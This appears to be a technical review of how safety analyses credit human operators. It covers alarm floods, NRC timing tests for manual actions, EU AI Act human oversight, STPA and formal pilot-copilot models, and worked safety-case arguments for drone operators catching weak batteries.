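| Situation | Operator fails to respond | One fatal accident every |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm response works as claimed | 10% of the time | 100,000 years |
| Operators miss the alarm half the time | 50% of the time | 20,000 years |
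| The alarm never sounds, because it uses the same sensor as the failed controller | 100% of the time | 10,000 years |

The case in the last row resembles what happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. A tank's level gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in. The alarms that should have warned the operators used the same gauge, so they didn't sound. An independent switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. The tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded.

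#### Alarm floods

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. A common threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every two and a half seconds. An operator in that position may silence alarms without reading them and miss the one credited in the safety analysis.

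Alarm floods are especially damaging because a serious disturbance can push many readings out of range at once, so the important alarm is likely to sound when the operator is busiest. The Process Improvement Institute observed in 2011 that other tasks are almost always under way when an alarm sounds, and that analysts can't predict what state the rest of the process will be in. A drill with a single alarm would miss this problem, as Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX did when they left out the other alerts.

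LOPA can make the problem harder to see because engineers usually analyse one accident scenario at a time. They might credit the same operator in five scenarios, and each credit could be reasonable on its own. But a power failure could trigger the alarms for all five at once, and the operator can't give each one full attention.

*Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* recommends removing unnecessary alarms and changing which ones are active according to the state of the plant. If a pump is supposed to be off, for instance, nobody needs a low-flow alarm. The operator also has to know which alarms are part of the safety system. Someone may have temporarily silenced one of these, so the plant needs to track which alarms are out of service.

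Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015) note in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* that HSE requires major-hazard sites to provide evidence that they designed their alarm systems properly and continue to review them. A review during a real disturbance would be particularly useful because it would show how many alarms the operator was handling.

### Manual actions at nuclear reactors

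When a reactor's owner wants its safety analysis to rely on a manual action, the NRC's main test is whether the operators have enough time. NRC guidance sets out how to apply the test to actions that back up a digital protection system. A software fault could disable several identical channels of such a system at once, so the plant needs another way to respond, which may be an operator. The owner works through these steps:

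1. Engineers calculate the time available, from the start of the event until the plant would exceed a safety limit.
2. They analyse the task to estimate the time required, including the time to notice and diagnose the problem.
3. They add a margin for things the estimate may have missed, such as a slow start or a mistake that the crew has to correct.
4. Licensed crews perform the actions in a simulator. Their average time should be no longer than the estimate, and every crew should finish within the time available with the margin to spare.
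5. The owner checks over the life of the plant that changes to equipment, procedures or training haven't made the result invalid.

Suppose operators have 30 minutes to start a backup cooling system. Engineers estimate that this will take 20 minutes and add a five-minute margin. Six crews then take 14, 16, 17, 19, 20 and 22 minutes. The action passes because the average, 18 minutes, is within the estimate and the slowest time plus the margin is 27 minutes, within the 30 available. If the slowest crew had taken 26 minutes, it would still have finished in time, but the action would have failed because the margin would bring the total to 31. NRC staff look more closely when the time required is within 30 minutes of the time available, as it is here.

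The test uses completion times, and six times well below the limit are better evidence that crews will be fast enough than a count of six successes would be. They show less about other kinds of failure, such as a crew diagnosing the wrong fault. NRC reviewers can use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability of failure, but the Halden experiments revealed large uncertainties in such estimates.

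The final step matters because credit for an operator action can become invalid without anyone noticing. If a plant moves a control or reduces its night shift, an action that used to take 20 minutes may take 30. Few other schemes link the original claim to later changes as directly.

#### Part 53

The NRC's new reactor licensing rules, Part 53, are meant to suit many designs, including some that need little help from operators in an accident. They explicitly require function allocation. Earlier US review guidance divided functions between people and automation, according to *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025).

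Part 53 adds more options. Under section 53.730, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, an applicant has to describe how it assigns each safety function to:

- human action
- automation
- active safety features, such as a pump
- passive safety features, such as cooling water that flows by gravity
- inherent characteristics, such as fuel that slows the nuclear reaction as it heats up

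The applicant must also provide a concept of operations that describes the roles of staff and automation in normal operation, emergencies, maintenance and testing. Section 53.440, *Design requirements*, requires an evaluation of how the design and human actions will together meet the safety requirements, so an applicant can't assess the equipment first and leave whatever remains to the operators.

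The rules distinguish plants that depend on operators to limit the effects of an accident from plants that don't. If a plant depends on operators in this way, its owner must support the proposed number and qualifications of operators with human factors analyses. Other plants still need staff to monitor the reactor continually. In both kinds of plant, operators must be able to shut down the reactor immediately from where they work.

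One staffing requirement comes close to recognising implicit safety contributions. The owner has to explain how operators will get help from someone with engineering expertise in situations "not covered by procedures or training", which implies that the written duties are incomplete. The requirement provides for people who can improvise, but the owner doesn't have to find out what they already do.

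Neither section limits operator credit, as the process industry does with its factor of ten, or requires an estimate of how much risk people remove. The function allocation starts from known safety functions, so it could miss implicit safety contributions. Owners must run a programme to learn from operating experience, which could reveal these contributions if it covered successes as well as faults.

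### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also relies on people to reduce risk. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

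As of December 2026, these requirements don't apply yet. The EU had planned to apply many of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The amended Article 113 of the EU AI Act applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They will apply to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028, as the European Commission confirms in its timeline.

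Article 14 will have a limited direct effect on the vehicles and machines that operators supervise. Cars, aircraft and trains come under separate EU safety laws, and the requirements for high-risk AI can apply to them only through those laws. The 2026 regulation extended this arrangement to machinery. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

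The same regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Its recitals exclude AI whose sole purpose is to assist users or optimise performance. A control-room assistant that its developer presents as a convenience could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if operators come to depend on it to notice problems.

Article 14 doesn't require evidence of how much the human overseer reduces risk. It has no equivalent of a controllability class, a failure rate or a comparison of time required with time available. A developer could provide clear displays, a stop button and a warning about automation bias without measuring what share of the system's errors operators catch. Article 9, on risk management, requires testing against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. A developer could include the overseer in those tests, but Article 14 doesn't require it.

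Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also examines how unevenly responsibility is divided between an AI system's provider and the organisation that uses it. The provider has to make it possible for people to be aware of automation bias, but the organisation controls the staffing, workload and training that affect whether they check the output. Awareness may not help much anyway, since a warning wouldn't have given the busy volunteers in the complacency experiments more time to check.

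Technical standards could fill part of this gap by specifying how to test an overseer's performance. Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU amended the law.

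## Finding unstated operator duties through hazard analysis and formal models

The rules for aircraft, cars, process plants and reactors mostly let engineers claim credit for operator actions that someone has already identified. The usual hazard analysis methods don't help much in finding unidentified actions, because they start from component failures.

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers tabulate each component, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event, such as an aircraft touching down with its wheels up, and trace it back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, the wheels might stay up because the hydraulic system and its backup both failed.

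A table of component failures has no row for a pilot's habit of double-checking the wheels, because a pilot isn't a component. *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis* (Sun and Fleming, 2022) states that fault trees, as the 1996 aviation guideline ARP 4761 prescribes them, don't consider humans or software at all. Nuclear analysts do include human errors in fault trees, but only errors in tasks they have already defined. Both the tables and the fault trees also tend to miss accidents in which nothing breaks. For example, two pilots could land with the wheels up because each thought the other had lowered them.

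### STPA and the landing gear

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover such accidents as well as component failures. Analysts treat safety as a control problem. A human or computer controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. Harm can follow if the controller sends the wrong command or omits a necessary one, even when all the equipment works. The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas, is the main guide to the method.

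Alves and colleagues applied STPA to a proposal to replace one of an airliner's two pilots with automation. In a normal crew, one pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments, talks to air traffic control and lowers the landing gear after checking that conditions are suitable. The researchers assigned this job to a hypothetical automated copilot and worked through the analysis in four steps. They meant it as a demonstration, so it isn't complete.

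1. **Losses and hazards.** The team listed the accidents it wanted to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard was that the gear is not down before touchdown. If the pilots don't know this, the aircraft may crash or catch fire. If they notice, they can go around, and the result is a delay.
2. **Control structure.** The team drew a diagram of who commands what and what feedback each controller gets. The human pilot and the automation got separate links to the landing gear, because a person presses a button and the automation sends a message over a network. A second diagram covered management, including training.
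3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team considered four ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. **Causal scenarios.** The team then looked for reasons why each unsafe action might happen.

The table applies the third step to lowering the gear. The first example is from the team's analysis, and the others are illustrations.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when safety requires it | The automation doesn't command the gear down before touchdown |
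| The controller gives it when it creates a hazard | The automation lowers the gear while the aircraft is flying too fast |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The automation lowers the gear too late for it to lock |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The automation ends the command before the gear is fully down |

In the fourth step, the team considered why the automation might leave the gear up. Its developers might have trained it to lower the gear only when the sensors showed that certain conditions were met, and the training might not have covered a sensor failure.

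A human pilot in the same situation might doubt the sensor and lower the gear anyway. This judgement is an unwritten duty. The written task, "Lower the landing gear", doesn't mention it, so a designer who automated only that task would leave it out. The first step hinted at the duty, since the same hazard led to either a crash or a delay depending on whether someone noticed it, but only the fourth step showed what a replacement for the pilot would have to notice. Alves and colleagues add that if a pilot operates the gear by hand because of a suspected sensor failure, the automation should question the action instead of sending the opposite command.

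When the controller is a person, analysts look for different causes. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists missing, late or unclear feedback, a mistaken understanding of how the system behaves, and errors or gaps in procedures. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give the example of an operator who must approve plans for a fleet of drones. The automation revises its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version, and approval comes too late. The constant revision causes the delay, not operator error. Someone also has to decide when a plan is good enough to stop revising it, a task the designers may never have listed.

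In STPA, analysts must come up with the scenarios themselves. Alves and colleagues write that the fourth step ultimately relies on creative thinking and knowing how the parts of the system interact. An analyst who had never heard of a pilot doubting a sensor might stop at "sensor fails" and recommend a better sensor. That could be a good recommendation, but the analysis would miss the pilot's contribution.

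### Shared control and missing scenarios

Standard STPA describes each unsafe action as one controller's command, which makes it easy to overlook problems that arise between controllers. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore developed an extension that became STPA-Teaming. Analysts first describe the relationship between controllers on seven dimensions:

- whether they are people, machines or both
- whether one supervises the other
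- whether they cooperate or compete
- how widely they are connected
- how they exchange information
- how fixed their roles are
- whether their designers developed them together

The analysts then look for nine dynamics of shared control. Three concern working together: keeping a common understanding, coordinating as peers and completing each other's control loops. Another three concern sharing, handing over or reassigning authority during operation. The last three are changes to the chain of command, the team's membership or the connections between its members. The researchers found examples of all nine in the 101 aerospace interactions they reviewed.

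Analysts also examine combinations of commands. If a pilot and an automated copilot can both lower the landing gear, the most obviously dangerous combination is that neither does so because each expects the other to. An analyst who asks what prevents this today may learn that a monitoring pilot prompts a colleague who forgets to call for the gear. That prompt may be an unwritten duty that exists only because two people share the work.

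The number of combinations grows quickly. Two controllers with two possible commands each have 16 combinations of commands given and not given, and three controllers with four commands each have 4,096, not counting differences in timing. The researchers wrote an algorithm that groups the combinations and automates part of the search.

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) applies the method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together. The analysis found causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but the method's developer carried out the new analysis, and a second analysis of any complex system may find something the first did not.

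STPA+, from Sun and Fleming, deals with situations that nobody put into the design model. Engineers can write a design in a formal language, add possible faults and have software check whether the design still meets its safety requirements. But the software can't check a situation that is missing from the model. STPA+ leaves component failures to these existing tools and concentrates on three kinds of omission:

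- The safety requirements may say what must happen but not when it has to start or stop.
- The model may leave out the conditions it depends on. An electric aircraft might be able to hold a certain descent angle only with enough battery charge and a light enough crosswind.
- The controller may have no way to cope when it can't find a safe action, decides too late or finds that an earlier decision has become unsafe.

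Sun and Fleming illustrate the timing problem with a car joining a main road. Suppose it is travelling at 25 metres per second, has 200 metres of merging lane left and needs three seconds to move across. It will run out of lane in eight seconds, so it must start merging within five. If traffic allows a safe merge only when the car starts between two and four seconds from now, the driver has a two-second window in which to start.

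Traffic may also tighten after the driver has chosen a gap. "Merge when it is safe" describes one decision, but a good driver keeps watching the gap while moving across and stops merging if it closes. Anyone automating the task has to include this checking, and STPA+ gives the designer a reason to look for it.

Sun and Fleming demonstrate their ideas on small examples and don't test whether engineers who use STPA+ find more scenarios than others. Their categories come from reasoning about what any controller must decide. The categories can help a designer think of duties that operators probably have, but finding out what operators actually do requires studying their work.

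### Starting from the work itself

Cognitive work analysis grew largely out of research by Jens Rasmussen, who also devised the three levels of performance used to classify pilots' recoveries. Analysts identify what the work has to achieve, what information it requires and what limits how people can do it, without assuming one correct sequence of steps.

Alves and colleagues used this method before STPA, and the results helped them draw the control structure for the landing gear. They interviewed a pilot with experience of two-pilot corporate jets. The pilot listed the activities in each phase of a flight, then went through cruise, approach and an emergency landing in more detail. For each function, the researchers recorded its trigger, the information it required, its output and how the pilots carried it out.

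Some triggers were formal, such as an instruction from air traffic control, but another was "the pilots' sense that something is wrong". The activities included looking outside, listening to other crews on the radio and building a mental picture of the traffic. A specification for an automated copilot could easily omit these because none of them involves moving a control. The researchers acknowledged that some of what happens in a cockpit is undocumented and that they couldn't capture every task. They also relied on one pilot, who may have been unaware of some habits.

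Longer observation can reveal uses of a tool that a short test misses. *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (Alexander, Herbert and Kelly) describes research on the strips air traffic controllers use to track flights. One study found few problems when controllers worked without strips for a short time. But a qualitative study by Ross found that controllers used the strips in various ways over longer periods, which the first study had not addressed. A designer who saw only the first study might have concluded that the strips were safe to remove.

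The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is Erik Hollnagel's way of modelling everyday work. Analysts describe each function by six aspects. For lowering the landing gear, they might write:

| Aspect | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The flying pilot calls for the gear |
| Output | The gear is down and locked |
| Precondition | The aircraft is slow enough |
| Resource | Hydraulic power, and a pilot who is free to act |
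| Control | The landing checklist |
| Time | Early enough to finish before touchdown |

The output of one function can be the input or precondition of another, so the functions form a network. Analysts ask the people who do the work how each function varies from day to day, then look for variations that could combine badly. For example, air traffic control might change the runway late, so that the monitoring pilot is busy entering the new approach and the flying pilot calls for the gear later than usual. Each delay is normal, but together they could cause the crew to lower the gear dangerously late.

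The analyst can then ask crews how they usually prevent this. They might say they prepare for both runways when they expect a change, or agree on who will watch for the gear. The analyst would then have found implicit safety contributions without anything having failed. However, FRAM doesn't estimate how often the bad combination occurs, and the analyst can include only variations that someone mentions or observes.

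### How much depends on the analysts

The comparative studies offer some support for STPA. Researchers at MIT used it to reanalyse a worked example from ARP 4761 about an aircraft's wheel brakes. They concluded that STPA found hazards the original process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations (quoted in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers). Ladkin (2014) replied in that discussion that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from it. An example written to teach a procedure is also easier to improve on than a full analysis by an experienced team.

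*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared STPA, FRAM and two other methods on a hypothetical workplace, checking the results against a benchmark analysis. STPA identified the largest share of the benchmark risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But only one analyst used each method, so the person using STPA may have been better at finding risks. In another test of STPA and two similar methods, researchers found only weak to moderate reliability and validity.

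Several analysts can find more hazards than one. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals performed poorly with that method but that pooling their results significantly improved validity. If three analysts each find 40% of the hazards independently, together they find 78% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), though in practice they would probably tend to miss the same ones. Adding an experienced operator might therefore help more than adding another engineer with similar training.

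Dallat and Salmon also had experts review the false alarms, and some turned out to be potentially credible risks. The benchmark had therefore counted some possibly useful findings as mistakes. This is a particular problem for implicit safety contributions, because a benchmark can't include a duty that its creators don't know about, and an analyst who discovered one might get a lower score.

### Checking a pilot and copilot by machine

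Alves and colleagues suggested that analysts using STPA also record what each part of a system assumes about the others, so they could check whether those assumptions are compatible. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* describes how a team led by Collins Aerospace did something similar for a pilot and an automated copilot.

The researchers modeled the system in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), which describes components and the information that passes between them. The pilot was one of these components. Using an add-on called AGREE, the researchers wrote a contract for each component, specifying what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Software then checked whether the contracts together ensured that the whole system behaved safely.

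In one scenario, tall buildings make satellite positioning (GPS) unreliable. The copilot compares GPS with two other position sensors, one based on laser measurements and one on the aircraft's motion. It warns the pilot if GPS disagrees with both and recommends another sensor, and the pilot agrees or disagrees. The design relies on this statement about the pilot:

*The pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" if, and only if, the copilot reported one step earlier that the sensor was unreliable.*

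In simple logic, this is:

U(t − 1) ⇔ A(t) ∨ D(t)

U means the copilot reports the sensor as unreliable, A means the pilot agrees, and D means the pilot disagrees. The letter t is the current step, ⇔ means "if and only if", and ∨ means "or".

The team used this to prove that an unreliable sensor can stay in use for only three reasons: the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable alternative was available one step earlier. Suppose GPS is in use and unreliable, was already unreliable one step ago, and the copilot had a reliable alternative to recommend at that point. The pilot must then have answered. If the pilot had agreed, the copilot would have changed sensors, but GPS is still in use, so the pilot must have disagreed.

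The process also exposed design errors. For example, the copilot program could recommend a new sensor without checking that it was reliable, although the architectural model required this check. A human copilot would probably have checked without being told, so comparing the program with the model helped to recover a duty missing from the program.

#### What the proof leaves out

The contract requires the pilot to answer, but the answer doesn't have to be correct. A pilot who rejected every warning, or accepted every warning without looking, would satisfy the contract, and the proof would still hold. The contract therefore omits the pilot's most valuable contribution here, which is judging whether the copilot is right.

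The words "only if" exclude another contribution. A real pilot might look out the window, see that the aircraft isn't where GPS shows it, and speak up before the copilot notices. The pilot in the model never does this. An engineer who used the model to decide what a replacement pilot must do would therefore miss both duties.

Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, recognised that engineers can't impose requirements on people as they do on software. Their result holds if the copilot meets its requirements and the pilot behaves as described. When they examined what happens if the pilot doesn't answer, two requirements failed. One was that the pilot answers, and the other was the rule about when an unreliable sensor can stay in use.

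The software produced a two-step example of the second failure. In the first step, the sensor in use is unreliable, a reliable one is available, and the pilot does not answer. In the second, the pilot still has not answered and the copilot is still using the unreliable sensor. Nothing in the equipment prevents the copilot from switching sensors, but the copilot is waiting for permission. This is plausible, since busy agents in the drone-delivery simulation also put off monitoring.

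Ganeriwala and colleagues also describe a copilot that can switch sensors by itself if the error falls within a set range and the pilot doesn't respond within five seconds. This protects against a distracted pilot, but a pilot who thinks the copilot is wrong has only those five seconds to notice the warning, check it and object. The design replaces the pilot's duty to answer with a duty to object in time, and the designers would need to test whether pilots can do that.

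A proof can't show whether real pilots behave as the model assumes, because the software checks only a description of the pilot. If real pilots answered only half the warnings, the proof would still be mathematically correct but wouldn't apply to the other half. Alexander and colleagues caution that model checking can't guarantee that events in a model will match reality. They also reject the common view of operators as machines that follow procedures, because following a procedure takes interpretation and judgement.

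The proof is still useful because it identifies behaviour that safety depends on. Engineers can measure in a simulator how often pilots answer the system, how long they take and how often they are right. They can also build some of this behaviour into the controls. For example, the Collins team suggested greying out the option to abort a landing when the aircraft isn't landing. For behaviour that the controls can't enforce, a safety case would need the simulator results as well as the proof.

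## Stating the operator's part in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine proofs, simulator results and service records, so it is a natural place to state what a system needs from its operator. Its parts are:

- claims, the statements the company wants others to accept, such as "weak batteries rarely cause a crash"
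- arguments, the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims or evidence beneath it
- evidence, such as test results
- context, the conditions in which a claim applies, such as the type of drone and the weather
- assumptions, which the argument takes as true without supporting them

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw the argument in a safety case. Engineers draw claims as rectangles, evidence as circles, and the reasoning that divides a claim into subclaims as parallelograms. Lines lead down from the top claim until each branch ends in evidence. Context and assumptions go at the side.

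*I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers favour Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), but companies typically write their safety cases as free text. One preliminary case, for airport surface surveillance, ran to 200 pages. Readers can easily overlook a single assumption about the operator in a document that long.

### A drone with a weak battery

Suppose a company delivers parcels by drone, and each remote operator supervises four drones. Some batteries have degraded and can't hold enough energy for the flight, which is the fault that Pritchett's group simulated. When a battery looks doubtful, the software warns the operator 40 seconds before takeoff. The operator checks the battery's history and either holds the drone or lets it take off. The software could ground every drone it flags, but most warnings are false alarms, so the company wants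 a person to decide.

The claim about the operator needs a number. The company expects 100 departures a year with a battery too weak for the flight, and will accept no more than five of those drones taking off. The top claim is therefore:

*The remote operator stops at least 95% of drones with too weak a battery from departing.*

It rests on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Observation that would defeat it |
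|---|---|---|
| Information: the operator can see whether the battery has enough energy for this flight | Bench tests that compare displayed and measured energy in old and cold batteries | A weak battery appears as full |
| Time: the operator can hold the drone within 40 seconds of the warning | Response times from trials, including delays in the radio link | The hold command arrives after takeoff |
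| Skill: the operator can tell a weak battery from a false alarm | Unannounced tests with ordinary operators | Operators clear warnings without checking the history |
| Authority: the operator can overrule the launch software without asking anyone | Tests of the hold command, the company's written rules, interviews with operators | An operator waits for a dispatcher's permission |
| Workload: the operator has enough attention to spare at busy times | Trials at the busiest hour, with other problems under way | An operator is still dealing with another drone when the countdown ends |

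The information claim can fail if the display shows charge as a percentage of what the battery can currently hold, as many displays do. A new battery might hold 100 watt-hours and a degraded one 60, but both could show 100% when full. If the flight needs 70 watt-hours including a reserve, an operator who trusts the percentage will release the degraded battery. The display has to compare the energy on board with the energy the flight needs.

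Time and workload need separate evidence. An operator with nothing else to do might take 15 seconds to check the battery and hold the drone, which is well within the limit. But suppose each drone also needs the operator for 30 seconds every ten minutes for other reasons, and the operator finishes one job before starting the next. With four drones, the operator is busy 20% of the time. A warning can wait no more than 25 seconds, so it fails if the current job has more than 25 of its 30 seconds left. This is true of one in six warnings that arrive during a job:

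20% × 1/6 = 3.3% of warnings

A trial with an idle operator wouldn't reveal any of these misses, which use up two-thirds of the 5% the company allows.

Any of the five claims can fail and cause a miss, so their failure rates roughly add up. Here the other four together can account for only 1.7%. An engineer who accepted a 95% success rate for each of the five could end up with an operator who stops only 77% of the weak batteries (0.95⁵, if the failures are independent).

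The company should therefore also test the whole task, using weak batteries that operators aren't expecting and a lock that prevents takeoff if they miss one. If operators stop all 59 drones, the result supports the 95% claim at 95% confidence. A test that allows one miss needs 93 drones. The company has to choose between these tests beforehand, because extending a test after a bad result makes it too easy to pass.

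Even then, the argument must include a reason to believe the five claims are enough. STPA could suggest more, such as a claim that nobody releases the drone after the operator has held it.

### Turning an assumption into a claim

A common shortcut is to attach the assumption "the operator will intervene" to a claim that weak batteries don't cause crashes. The argument then looks complete, because an assumption needs no evidence. But the assumption doesn't specify which operator will intervene, how quickly or how often, so it would be hard to disprove by observation.

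An engineer can turn it into a claim in four steps:

1. State who acts, what they do, by when, how often and in what conditions.
2. List what the person needs in order to succeed, and make each need a smaller claim.
3. Attach evidence to each one, and write down what would defeat it.
4. If there is no evidence yet, mark the claim as undeveloped, which GSN does with a small diamond, and take no operator credit for it.

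Some assumptions will remain. The drone company might assume that the wind forecast is accurate, for example, because it can't test the forecast before every flight. It can still compare forecasts with the wind its drones encounter, and change the argument if the two differ too much.

### What current guidance asks about operators

Researchers at the University of York have written two guides to safety cases for autonomous systems. SACE covers the whole system, and AMLAS covers its machine-learning components. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) explain that a case written with AMLAS can become part of one written with SACE.

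#### SACE

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, advise developers to define clearly how people and the system share responsibility, including when a person has to monitor and intervene. They also list the familiar difficulties of handing control to a person, which are poor monitoring, declining skills and slow takeovers. In one experiment, drivers needed about 35 seconds to steer steadily. They add that it may be unclear who is in control, and that a person may misunderstand the system's safe behaviour, override it and make things worse.

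These points cover most of the drone argument, although workload doesn't have its own entry. Unsafe override would matter if the operator could also order a drone in flight to land, since a false alarm might then bring a healthy drone down somewhere dangerous.

However, all this advice appears in notes, which only clarify the guidance, and not in the requirements, which use the word "shall". Developers must identify unsafe transitions between autonomous and human control and reduce their risk, but they could do so without collecting evidence on each difficulty in the notes. A table of example transitions lists ending autonomous operation outside the system's intended conditions as something that "should be safe". Alves and colleagues found a similar assumption behind autopilots that disconnect.

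SACE also focuses on one autonomous system at a time. A developer who applied it to one drone could easily leave out the other three that also need the operator's attention.

#### AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, advise developers to take human oversight into account when they decide what a machine-learning component has to achieve. This can make a large difference. Suppose a learned model grounds drones with weak batteries, and no more than 1% of the weak batteries may get through. If an operator catches 95% of those the model misses, the model can miss 20%:

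0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

Without the operator, the model could miss only 1%.

The AMLAS argument then explicitly assumes that the component's requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues note that the safety case for the whole system should support this assumption. This division of work is sensible, but it depends on the two teams talking to each other. If the team responsible for the whole system also assumes the operator's contribution without checking it, nobody has supported the figure that allowed the model to miss 20 times as many weak batteries.

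#### UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles and other products. Its third edition added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The scope of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that nobody supervises the driving or is expected to intervene, but it includes what people contribute outside normal operation, such as maintenance.

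A technician who replaces old batteries would fit this scope well. An operator who has to catch weak batteries before each departure fits less well, because the system then depends on supervision in normal operation. A company could still structure its case as the standard suggests, but it would need other guidance for the operator. According to UL, the standard also has no pass or fail criteria and doesn't set acceptable levels of risk, so the company would have to justify its own 95% target.

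#### Human-factors work

*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from the York programme that developed AMLAS and SACE. Only one project used a method to understand the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings that the technology would join. It used observations and interviews to study an AI tool for the Welsh ambulance service. Another project called its framework "human-centred" because the framework predicted how drivers would take over from automation, but the project didn't examine the wider system.

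The reviewers judged the projects retrospectively, so some projects may have done more than their reports show. The finding is still notable because Habli also helped write both York guides. The team had only begun to develop the human-centred assurance framework it wants to work alongside the guides.

Under this approach, the drone company would watch dispatchers, technicians and operators at work before writing the five claims. It might find that technicians already set aside batteries that feel unusually warm, an implicit safety contribution that the warning system had never needed to replace.

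Control-room assessments can help provide the evidence. SINTEF (2025), a Norwegian research organisation, publishes the CRIOP method, which has checklists for job organisation, procedures, training and the working environment. The latest version includes scenarios for people who remotely control autonomous ferries, and guidelines on collaboration between people and AI. For example, such an assessment could reveal that the drone operator also answers customers' calls, and the workload trials would then have to include those calls.

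### Keeping the argument true in service

A claim about an operator that is true on the first day may no longer hold a year later. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, include this in what they call assurance uncertainty, and recommend monitoring for gaps between predicted and actual behaviour. The top claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) must hold throughout the system's life. SACE covers only the work before a system enters service, so a company that follows it needs a separate plan for the period in service.

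AMLAS requires companies to monitor key assumptions in operation and to respond if one fails. In one of its examples, a self-driving car hands control back to a driver when it gets too dark for the pedestrian detector. That response depends on the driver being ready, so it needs its own claim and evidence.

The drone company could record the following:

- every warning, how long the operator took to respond, and what else the operator was doing
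- every drone that an operator held, and whether tests later found a weak battery
- every drone that took off with too little energy, including those that got home because of a tailwind
- every time someone removed a weak battery before any warning appeared

The third item matters because a lucky flight is still a miss. The last can reveal contributions that should become new claims.

Counting misses is a slow way to detect a decline in operators' performance. With 25 weak batteries a quarter, the company might decide to investigate whenever operators miss three or more. If the true miss rate is 5%, it would investigate in about one quarter in eight. If the rate doubles to 10%, it would still investigate in fewer than half of quarters. Response times give an earlier warning because every alert produces one, including false alarms. If the usual response slows from 15 seconds to 25, the company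 can act before a weak battery gets through.

Some changes should reopen the case immediately, without waiting for the data:

| Change | Claims to check first |
|---|---|
| The battery history moves to another screen | Information, time |
| New software launches drones 25 seconds after a warning instead of 40 | Time, workload |
| Contractors take over the night shift | Skill, authority |
| The software resolves more problems itself, so operators practise less | Skill |
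| Each operator supervises eight drones instead of four | Workload |

In the last case, other jobs would occupy the operator 40% of the time instead of 20%, and 6.7% of warnings would come too late. This exceeds the 5% allowance even if nothing else goes wrong. The 6.7% is also an underestimate, because it leaves out jobs that queue up behind one another.

Updating a long safety case by hand is slow and expensive, as Sivakumar and colleagues point out, and a busy company may put it off. Linking each claim to the changes that could affect it would let engineers recheck one part of the argument instead of 200 pages. *ACCESS* (2024) goes further and proposes doing some assurance work during operation, so that the safety case evolves with the system. Software can automatically update the operator response time recorded in the case, but someone still has to find out why operators have slowed down.

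### Confirmation bias

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists weak guidance on building arguments, poor handling of uncertainty and confirmation bias among the criticisms of safety cases. People who have to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Leveson has long argued that engineers should instead look for ways a system could be unsafe.

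In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a widespread belief, after decades of flying, that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case. A company whose operators have always caught weak batteries could easily make the same mistake.

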